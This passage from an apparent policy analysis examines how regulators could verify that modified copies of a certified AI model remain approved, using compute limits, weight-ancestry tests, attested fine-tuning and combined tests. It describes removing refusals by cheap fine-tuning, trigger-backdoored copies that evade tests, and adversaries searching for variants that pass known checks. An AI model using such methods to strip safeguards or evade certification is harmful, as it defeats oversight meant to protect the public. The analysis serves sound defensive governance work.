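- a copy with changes other than fine-tuning,
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations,
- a copy combined with other software.

The governor vetoed the bill. Under its definition, the re-saved, renumbered, 4-bit, pruned, specialised, unguarded and trigger copies would have been derivatives of the original. Pistillo and Villalobos think the second item of the definition could have included distillation, in which case the student would also have been a derivative.

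SB 53, which California passed the following year, is vaguer. It requires a developer to publish a report before deploying a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, but it does not define the phrase. The largest developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide what is substantial. They can use criteria other than compute, but two developers could treat the same change differently.

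Pistillo and Villalobos propose that a distilled model should fall under the rules whenever its teacher exceeds the compute threshold. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, similarly covered models distilled from frontier models if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The state later amended the act.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a hybrid legal test for the EU. It combines a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", which looks for risks that the modification introduces or makes worse. They organise the scan using Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection. In one of their examples, a model is fine-tuned on news reports and its output then falsely accuses a professor of a crime. Causing such a fault takes very little compute, so only consequence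 scanning could catch it. However, a person has to think through the consequences of each modification, because a chip cannot do this.

Hacker and Holweg also rank ways of customising a model by how deeply they intervene in it. Changing settings such as temperature ranks near the bottom, fine-tuning near the top and distillation highest. A method's rank may not match the size of its effect, as the earlier example of a higher temperature showed.

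### Whether effort predicts effect

A compute limit makes sense as a definition only if changes that use little compute are small. For general ability this is roughly true. Pistillo and Villalobos cite studies in which fine-tuning mostly adjusted abilities a model already had. They say it usually takes less than 1% of pre-training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Even so, all three families of fine-tuned models they plot improved on tests with less than 10% of the original compute, one of them in mathematics.

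The premise fails for refusals. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples made a model answer most harmful requests. If each example had 500 tokens and the training went through them five times, the fine-tuning processed 250,000 tokens. Llama 2, the model family in the experiment, was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so the change took about one eight-millionth of the original compute.

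The money involved was small from the start. In 2023, researchers reported removing the refusals from the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model for under $200. The Commission's second method of estimating compute turns such a budget into operations. It multiplies the number of chips, the time in seconds, the chip's peak speed and the share of that speed actually in use. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, $200 rents one chip for 100 hours. With the speed and usage that the Commission assumes for one common chip, the result is

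1 × 360,000 × (3 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A third of that model's original compute is about 2.8 × 10²³, or more than 5,000 times as much. By 2026, Casper and colleagues were describing thousands of training steps for tens of dollars. Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits takes no training compute, yet it can restore knowledge that a developer had removed.

A large training effort can also have a small effect. Wallace and colleagues assumed a budget in the millions of dollars, but their training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking.

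No compute limit can therefore distinguish the specialised copy from the unguarded one. Both may take around 10¹⁸ operations, and the unguarded copy may well take fewer. A limit is more useful to an authority that did not rely on refusals when it approved the original and now wants to know whether anyone could have added a dangerous new skill. Using little compute makes this less likely but does not rule it out, because good training data can replace much of the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by up to about ten times.

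The authority also cannot determine the training compute from the candidate's file. The distance the weights moved is a poor guide, since in Chauvin and colleagues' experiment full fine-tuning moved them 250 times as far as LoRA training did, though both ran for 256 steps. A modifier can also misreport the compute, so enforcing the limit requires evidence from the hardware that did the training.

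### Recognising descent from the weights

It is much easier to tell from the files whether a candidate's weights descend from the certified model's. Training from scratch starts with random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with weights that have almost nothing in common position by position. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and usually changes them only a little.

A simple test uses the cosine similarity that Wang measured. For two independent tables of N random numbers centred on zero, the similarity is typically within about 1/√N of zero. For 4,096 × 4,096 tables that is 0.00024, so a similarity of 0.01 would be about 40 times the usual chance variation.

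Descendants score far higher than that. If two weight tables have the same norm and the relative distance between them is d, their similarity is 1 − d²/2. The similarities in the table come from applying this formula to distances from earlier sections, except for the pruned weight tables, where the similarity follows from the share of the squared weights that remains.

| Change to the certified table | Approximate similarity |
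|---|---|
| Rounding to 4 bits | 0.99 |
| Instruction training, the largest of Wang's eight pairs | 0.99 |
| Removing the smallest half of the weights | 0.96 |
| Removing the smallest 90% of the weights | 0.66 |
| The most heavily specialised Qwen model | 0.66 |
| Training from a separate random start | 0.00 |

Real weights are not independent random numbers, and unrelated models may share some structure, such as unusually large entries in the same places. A shuffling test accounts for this.

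1. Calculate the similarity between the certified model and the candidate.
2. Put the certified model's hidden units in a random order, which leaves its function unchanged, and calculate the similarity again. Repeat 999 times.
3. If the original order gives a higher similarity than all 999 shuffles, the p-value is 0.001.

If the candidate had started from separate random weights, we would not expect its unit 17 to resemble the certified model's unit 17 more than any other unit, so shuffling the units would not reduce the similarity. For a true descendant, shuffling removes nearly all the similarity, as it did in Wang's experiment.

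The renumbered copy fails this test until software puts its units back in order. Shuffling the units then no longer gives a baseline, because the software would undo each shuffle. The authority would instead have to compare the copy's score with the scores of models it knows to be unrelated.

Merging complicates the idea of descent. Averaging the certified model with an unrelated model whose tables have the same norm produces a model with a similarity of about 0.71 to each. People usually merge models that share a base, and the result then closely resembles both parents and the base. The test shows that the certified model and the merged model are related, but not how much of the merged model's behaviour comes from the certified one.

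### Descendants and siblings

Many developers publish both a base model and a chat model trained from it. Suppose the certified model C is the chat version of a base B, and another company trains its own assistant, M, from B. M does not descend from C. But if C and M are each 3% from B and the two changes are unrelated, M is √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2% from C, and its similarity to C is above 0.99. A test based only on similarity would accept M.

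If the authority also has B, it can check whether M contains the change that turned B into C. It calculates

t = ⟨M − B, C − B⟩ / ‖C − B‖²,

where ⟨X, Y⟩ multiplies matching entries of two tables and adds up the results. If M started from C and someone fine-tuned it for something unrelated, t is about 1. If M started from B, t is about 0. The calculation becomes unreliable if two companies train the same base on similar instructions, because their changes may then share a direction. It also cannot show which of two models came first, so the authority needs a dated register of hashes as well.

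Similar answers are weaker evidence of descent than similar weights, because shared training data or distillation can also make two models answer alike. If the owner trained the original to give a fixed, odd reply to a particular phrase, the same reply from another model is better evidence. A model distilled from the original would probably not learn that reply unless the phrase happened to be in its training data.

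In a dispute over copying, a model's owner wants to prove that another model descends from it, and the copier wants to hide this. With an approved-model list, the person running the candidate wants its descent from the certified model recognised. The test is then hard to cheat, because a model with a different origin would need weights like those of the certified model. But an adversary can pass without cheating by fine-tuning the certified model into an unguarded or trigger copy, which does descend from it.

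Ancestry is therefore a poor reason to accept a candidate, but it has other uses. It establishes the starting point that a worst-case approval depends on. If the authority withdraws a certificate because it has found a trigger or a dangerous skill in the original, ancestry also identifies the descendants, any of which may have the same fault. Operators would then want to hide the descent, so the authority would need the more elaborate tests.

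### Approving a procedure

Under a procedure rule, a candidate M counts as the certified model if an approved operation made it from the certified weights C. Let F be the program that carries out the operation, D its data and s its settings. The authority accepts M if M = F(C, D, s), where F is on its list and D and s are within published limits.

Anyone can confirm this for simple operations by repeating them. Rounding applies a fixed rule to each small block of weights separately, so the same program with the same settings should give the same file on another machine. The authority can round the certified weights itself, hash the result and add the hash to its list. It can do the same for re-saving, renumbering with a stated order, and removing the smallest 30% of the weights.

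Fine-tuning is harder to repeat, because small rounding differences between machines carry over from each step to the next. A repeat on other hardware would rarely produce the same file. Attestation can replace repetition here, using the hardware features described earlier.

1. A protected area of the chip hashes the starting weights and confirms that they are the certified ones.
2. It hashes the training program, the settings and the data.
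3. It runs the training.
4. It hashes the finished weights and signs a record that contains all these hashes.
5. Any chip that later loads the finished weights checks the signature and compares the hash.

The final check is as exact as the file test, but it accepts far more files because every approved training run adds one. The record can also include the number of operations, which is evidence that a compute limit otherwise lacks. Scher and Thiergart's tamper-proof record of changes has a similar purpose. But the scheme depends on the chip's protection, and according to most assessments, current chips probably could not withstand an attack by a hostile state.

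The data is the main difficulty. The law firm and someone who wants a model without refusals could use the same program, settings and number of tokens. Their records would differ only in the hash of the data, which doesn't reveal its content. The authority could require the data itself, but the firm's contracts are confidential. A screening program inside the protected area could read the contracts without disclosing them. It would reject openly harmful examples, but not the 100 harmless examples in Wei and colleagues' experiment.

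The record therefore has to include a test of the new model. After training, the protected area could send it a fixed set of dangerous requests and sign the share of them that the model refused. *Attestable Audit* already links a model's hash to test results in this way.

A procedure rule also offers some protection against the trigger copy, which passed every output and capability test. Someone who trains a trigger into a model usually needs examples that contain the phrase or something related to it. An inspector who can read the data or run a program over it has perhaps 10,000 examples to search instead of 10⁵⁰ possible prompts. A careful adversary would make the examples look ordinary, so the inspector might still miss them. But the adversary would have to leave them in a signed record, and could no longer edit the weights by hand, since no approved procedure would allow it.

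### Change plans in medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, already has something like a procedure rule. Since a 2022 change in the law, manufacturers can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with a device. For devices that use AI, the FDA recommends that the plan describe the planned modifications, set out a protocol for making and testing each one, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining method and the acceptance criteria for the new version. A change that follows the authorised plan does not need a new submission.

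An authority could attach a similar plan to each certified model. The figures here are only illustrations.

| Planned change | Limits | Acceptance criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 4 bits | One named program with fixed settings | Refusals within 2 points of the original; no return of unlearned knowledge |
| Pruning | At most the smallest 30% of weights | Refusals within 2 points; ordinary skills within 5 points |
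| Fine-tuning for translation | At most 10 million tokens, with the data kept for inspection | Refusals within 2 points, both at 16 bits and after rounding to 4 bits |

The refusal test would take about 600 requests per model, as calculated earlier, which is a small burden for a business that wants a specialised copy. The comparison with medicine is weaker in one respect, because the FDA deals with a known manufacturer that changes its own product and can lose its authorisation. Most modifiers of an openly available model are unknown to both the developer and the authority, so the authority has to rely on the signed record for much of the assurance that the FDA gets from reputation and inspections.

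A related EU rule covers AI systems in high-risk uses such as recruitment and medicine, where a "substantial modification" can require a new assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) concludes that an update under a change control plan declared in advance would probably not count as a substantial modification. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and the report's series had support or input from Apple, Microsoft and other members.

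CERRE uses a hypothetical hospital to show what such a plan can miss. One system estimates each patient's surgical risk, a second uses the estimate to advise on anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first system retrains it on data from newer patients, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for the elderly. A given risk score now describes a different group of patients, so the alarms may get worse even though the alarm system hasn't changed. Similarly, an updated translation model could meet all its acceptance criteria and still cause errors in a program that reads its translations.

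CERRE also points out that the first assessment determines which later changes count as foreseen, so a provider has to choose how broadly to define that assessment. Under an approved-model list, a developer would have the same reason to ask for a broad plan. To counter this, the authority could require tests at the plan's limits before approving it, for instance on a copy pruned by the full 30%.

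### What a model's history does to the eight copies

The compute column assumes a limit of one third of the original compute and a modifier who reports truthfully. The procedure column assumes a plan like the one above, with tests of the result.

| Copy | Training compute | Ancestry | Approved procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-saved | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Renumbered | Accepted | Accepted after alignment | Refused unless the plan includes reordering |
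| 4-bit | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted if it passes the tests |
| Pruned | Accepted | Accepted | Depends on the share |
| Specialised | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted if it passes the tests |
| Unguarded | Accepted | Accepted | Refused, because it fails the refusal test |
| Trigger | Accepted | Accepted | Refused if made outside the procedure; otherwise depends on inspection of the data |
| Student | Outside the rule, since nobody modified the original's weights | Refused | Refused unless the plan includes distillation |

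The compute and ancestry rules both accept all of the first seven copies. They differ most clearly from the capability rule on the student, which a capability test may accept because it is no more skilled than its teacher. Under the ancestry rule, the student is a new model even if it gives the same answers.

The procedure rule makes more distinctions, but a copy can fail it for lack of paperwork. A business that fine-tuned the certified model on ordinary hardware last year has no signed record, so it would have to repeat the training on an approved chip or apply for its own certificate, even if its copy is as safe as one with a record.

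## Chains of small changes and combined tests

Whether a tolerance applies to weights, outputs or capabilities, small permitted changes can add up as developers repeatedly update a model. An authority that distrusts any single measure will want to use several, which changes how often the combined check gives the wrong result.

### Twenty steps of one percent

Exact sameness carries over along a chain. If file A has the same hash as file B, and B has the same hash as C, then A and C match too. The same is true of models that compute the same function. Sameness within a tolerance τ does not carry over, because the differences can add up. If B is within τ of A, and C is within τ of B, then C can be up to 2τ from A, and after n such steps the distance can reach nτ.

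Suppose the limit on weight distance is 5%, and someone changes the weights twenty times, each time by 1% of the certified model's norm and always in the same direction. Each version passes when the authority compares it with the previous one, but the last version is 20% from the original, four times the limit. With twenty steps of 5%, the last version would be 100% from the original, as far away as a model whose weights are all zero.

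Twenty 1% changes in unrelated directions move a model only about 4.5% (√20 × 1%) from the original, so it could still pass a test against the certified version. Someone who steers every change in the same direction can move it the full 20%. Updates made in good faith can also point the same way, for instance if a developer trains against the same weakness every month.

The KL divergence between the first and last versions of a model can exceed the sum of the divergences between successive versions. If three successive versions refuse a request with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the divergences at each step are 0.14 and 0.09, but the divergence from the first version to the last is 0.51.

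Drug regulators call this problem biocreep. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes a cycle in which a slightly worse treatment becomes the standard for the next generation of trials. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* gives an example of four successive trials whose new treatments are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard. Careless trials make the problem worse. If 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the two groups look more alike, and the chance of wrongly accepting the new drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Similarly, an operator who secretly answered some test prompts with the certified model would make the modified model look more like it.

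Some proposals for monitoring AI models compare each version only with the one before. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) count a behaviour as shifted when its score changes by more than a threshold between consecutive versions. In their example, a medical assistant correctly recommends urgent help 85% of the time, then 90%, then 20%, and a threshold of 10 points catches the drop. Eight successive falls of 9 points would take the assistant from 90% to 18% without crossing the threshold. The definition suits their aim of explaining marked changes, but it would be a poor rule for approval.

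### Which version to compare with

The obvious remedy is to compare every candidate with the certified model. No sequence of steps can then end more than 5% away from it, and the comparison always uses the only version that the authority fully tested. *A victim of its own progress* similarly recommends that margins for migraine drugs be based at least partly on the original placebo trials of the comparison drug.

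If every version is compared with the original certified model, even a well-maintained model will eventually fail the test. Developers keep finding new ways around a model's refusals and training it to resist them. After 25 unrelated updates of 1% each, the model is 5% from the original. If 5% is the limit, the next update fails, however useful it is, while the old version stays approved despite its known weaknesses. Operators who want to keep their certificates then have a reason to avoid security updates.

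An authority could also set a new reference at intervals, after a full re-test. The table compares the three rules under a 5% limit.

| Reference | 1% changes in one direction | Unrelated 1% changes |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version | Never refused | Never refused |
| Certified model | Sixth refused | 26th refused |
| Certified model, replaced after a full re-test every ten updates | Sixth refused | Never refused |

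Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, requires an update to be clearly better than the current version on at least one stated goal, and not worse than a fixed reference by more than a small margin on any protected capability. The second condition limits only losses, so a model that becomes safer does not use up its tolerance. Replacing the fixed reference requires a separate "bridge test" against the old one, and Lonkar derives a limit on the total loss along the chain of references. If the refusal rate for dangerous requests may fall by up to 1 point with each new reference, five replacements can lower it by 5 points, so an authority could cap the total loss over the model's lifetime. Lonkar has tested the statistics in simulation but not on a real AI system.

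Another way to make room for updates is to limit where they act. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) points out that a useful update is supposed to change decisions, so a small tolerance over all inputs cannot certify it. Under its method, the developer declares before training which inputs the update will affect, and a test checks that decisions on all other inputs change no more than the model's own decisions vary between repeated runs. For a security update, the declared inputs might be documents with hidden instructions. The authority would still have to test behaviour on the declared inputs and refuse declarations so broad that they cover most uses.

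Expiry dates also address changes outside the weights. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots, warns that a claim of safe deployment can stop being valid without an obvious failure, for example after a change in tools, users or connected software. It suggests targeted re-tests after minor changes and a new evaluation after changes to core behaviour. A certificate that expires after two years would force the authority to examine the model again, with better tests than it had before. But if the authority falls behind, chips could stop running a hospital's model even though nothing is wrong with it. Expiry also does little to limit a chain of small changes unless each version is compared with a fixed reference. A model updated monthly could go through 24 changes of 5% each before its certificate expired.

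A tighter tolerance slows the drift but needs larger tests. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered and published drug trials, notes that designers may choose wide margins to avoid the time and cost of huge trials. An authority would face the same temptation, since halving the tolerance quadruples the number of questions a test needs.

### Running several tests

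Suppose the authority uses five tests whose errors are independent, and refuses any candidate that fails one. If each test wrongly refuses 5% of harmless candidates, the five together refuse about 23% of them (1 − 0.95⁵). But a harmful candidate is accepted only if it passes every test, so if each test misses 20% of harmful candidates, the five together miss only about 0.03% (0.2⁵).

The authority can reduce false rejections by making each test less sensitive or by allowing one failure. The table's figures for the less sensitive tests are based on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve.

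| Rule | Harmless candidates refused | Harmful candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 5% | 20% |
| Five tests, refuse after one failure | 23% | 0.03% |
| Five tests with a 1% false alarm rate each, refuse after one failure | 5% | 1.6% |
| Five tests, refuse after two failures | 2% | 0.7% |

Real tests are not independent. A heavily pruned copy that fails a test of ordinary skills, for example, will probably also fail a test of output divergence. As a result, the combined check rejects fewer harmless candidates than the table suggests, but it also misses more harmful ones. If 2% of harmful candidates misbehave only on inputs that none of the tests contain, the check will accept at least that 2%, however many tests the authority adds.

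The chance of passing a harmful update also grows over a series of updates. If a test has a 5% chance of passing a harmful update, the chance that at least one of twenty harmful updates passes is 64%. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) spreads a single error budget over an unlimited series. One simple way to do this is to allow the kth update an error rate of 0.05/(k(k + 1)). These rates never add up to more than 5%, but the tenth update gets only 0.045% and needs about 2.2 times as many test questions as the first. The budget limits the chance of a wrong verdict, but small losses can still add up even when every verdict is correct. If each update may score 1 point lower than the previous version, the model may lose 20 points over twenty updates.

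Balachandran also reduces the human judging needed for each re-test. The old and new models are equally right or wrong wherever they give the same answer, so people need to judge only the cases where they differ. If the models disagree on 1% of inputs and the tolerance is 2 points, nobody has to judge anything. In his experiments, 56% of harmless updates passed without any human judgement. When people did have to judge, they typically judged 327 answers instead of 2,906. The method works for answers that either match or don't, such as a choice between categories, but not for free text graded for quality. The largest language models he tested had 1.4 billion weights.

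### A candidate chosen to pass

The low false acceptance rate in the table applies only when harmful candidates arrive at random. An adversary instead searches for one that passes, and the argument that such a search defeats combined tests has four premises.

1. The adversary knows the tests, including their prompts and tolerances.
2. The adversary can run the tests in private as often as they like.
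3. At least one model passes every test and still does what the adversary wants.
4. Finding that model costs less than it is worth to the adversary.

If all four hold, the adversary submits only that model, and the check accepts it every time, so the 0.03% figure does not affect the result.

The first two premises hold if the authority publishes its tests and the certified model's weights are public. The trigger copy, which passes ordinary output and capability tests, supports the third. The fourth depends on how much the search costs. If 0.03% of harmful variants pass by luck, someone making variants at random would need about 3,100 on average before one passed. At $20 of training each, they would cost about $62,000, which many companies and criminal groups could afford. A search guided by earlier failures should cost less. The search would cost more if few harmful models could pass the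 tests, and no amount of money would be enough if none could.

Honest developers can unintentionally do a milder version of the same thing. Someone who tries fifty ways of compressing a model and submits the version with the best test score has also selected for passing the test. Some of that score will be luck, so the compressed model may do worse in use than the score suggests.

### What the replies cost

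Keeping the test prompts secret challenges the first two premises. Lonkar recommends that developers freeze the candidate before the test sample is drawn and stop treating a sample as fresh once its results have been used to change the candidate. This prevents training on the exact questions, but the adversary can still write similar ones and train on those, and fresh prompts do not help against the trigger copy.

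Writing fresh prompts for every test also takes a lot of work. At 600 dangerous requests per refusal test, a thousand applications a year would need 600,000 new requests. Questions that specialists have to write are much harder to replace. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of cases that runs again after every model change, which keeps results comparable but gives an adversary a fixed target. *RADE* (2026) combines a persistent set with a fresh one. Secrecy also creates a legal problem, because a business cannot easily challenge the rejection of its application if it may not see the questions.

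If the authority uses new prompts for each application, an adversary gets another chance to pass by luck every time it applies. A harmful candidate with a 5% chance of passing each time has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 applications. The authority therefore has to limit applications, charge for them or demand stronger evidence each time. It also has to know who is applying, because otherwise the adversary can reapply under another name.

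Random re-tests after approval make one lucky pass less useful. If each re-test has a 10% chance of exposing a harmful model, 22 re-tests expose it about 90% of the time. Re-tests don't help against the trigger copy either, and they require the authority to have continuing access to operators' machines. With monthly re-tests and a false alarm rate of 1%, a harmless model has an 11% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

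Wider safety margins address the third premise. If real harm begins when a model refuses 5 points fewer dangerous requests than the original, the authority can set the limit at 2 points. This leaves less room for harmful models to pass, but the test needs about six times as many questions. Widening the margin also fails with weight distance, because a tighter limit would exclude the harmless 4-bit copy before the unguarded one.

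Using several independent testers makes it harder for an adversary to prepare for the whole check. If an adversary has a 70% chance of anticipating each tester's methods, the chance of anticipating three unrelated testers is 34%. Testers who read the same papers and use the same benchmarks offer less protection. Each added tester also needs access to the candidate, which raises the cost and the risk of a leak. If any one tester could veto a candidate, three unrelated testers with a 5% false alarm rate each would refuse 14% of harmless candidates.

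### Ratings against a fine-tuner

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) covers ways of controlling a model in use other than testing. It rates twenty governance mechanisms against adversaries who are developers, operators, users or fine-tuners, each at low, medium and high levels of resources. Monitoring mechanisms record what a system does, enforcement mechanisms restrict what it can do, and verification mechanisms provide evidence that the records or claims are true, including evidence of which model is running.

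The counts below cover the fine-tuner at all three levels.

| Kind of mechanism | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 0 | 3 | 1 | 14 |
| Verification | 4 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Enforcement | 0 | 7 | 5 | 9 |

Ansari's explanation is that fine-tuning changes the model itself. Monitoring can record the new model's activity without revealing that anyone changed it. Enforcement that depends on the model's trained behaviour, as some output filtering does, fails once fine-tuning removes that behaviour. Evidence of which model is running reflects the change however the new model behaves. Controls outside the model, such as a separate filter or a limit on each account, can still work after fine-tuning unless the adversary also runs the platform. Ansari gives these controls no credit in the ratings, and counting them would raise some of the enforcement scores.

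Verification's lead is weaker than the table suggests. Three of its four "adequate" ratings are for reports of capability tests, and Ansari marks these for reconsideration because a fine-tuner could skip the test, substitute another model or misreport the result. Even an honest report might show no change in a copy without safeguards. The fourth is for attestation inside protected hardware, against a fine-tuner with medium resources. Attestation is rated only "partial" against one with low resources, which is odd because a weaker adversary should be easier to stop.

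Ansari assigned all these ratings alone. A second person checked the technical readiness ratings for seven of the twenty mechanisms, but not the ratings against adversaries. The evidence comes from four large commercial providers, so we can learn little from it about people who run downloaded models on their own machines. Ansari found no mechanism adequate against an operator with the resources of a state.

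Attestation is rated above filters and logs for an approved-model list. But an authority that wants to accept the specialised copy and refuse the unguarded one must still add a tolerance or a further test, and a fine-tuner can then aim to meet it.
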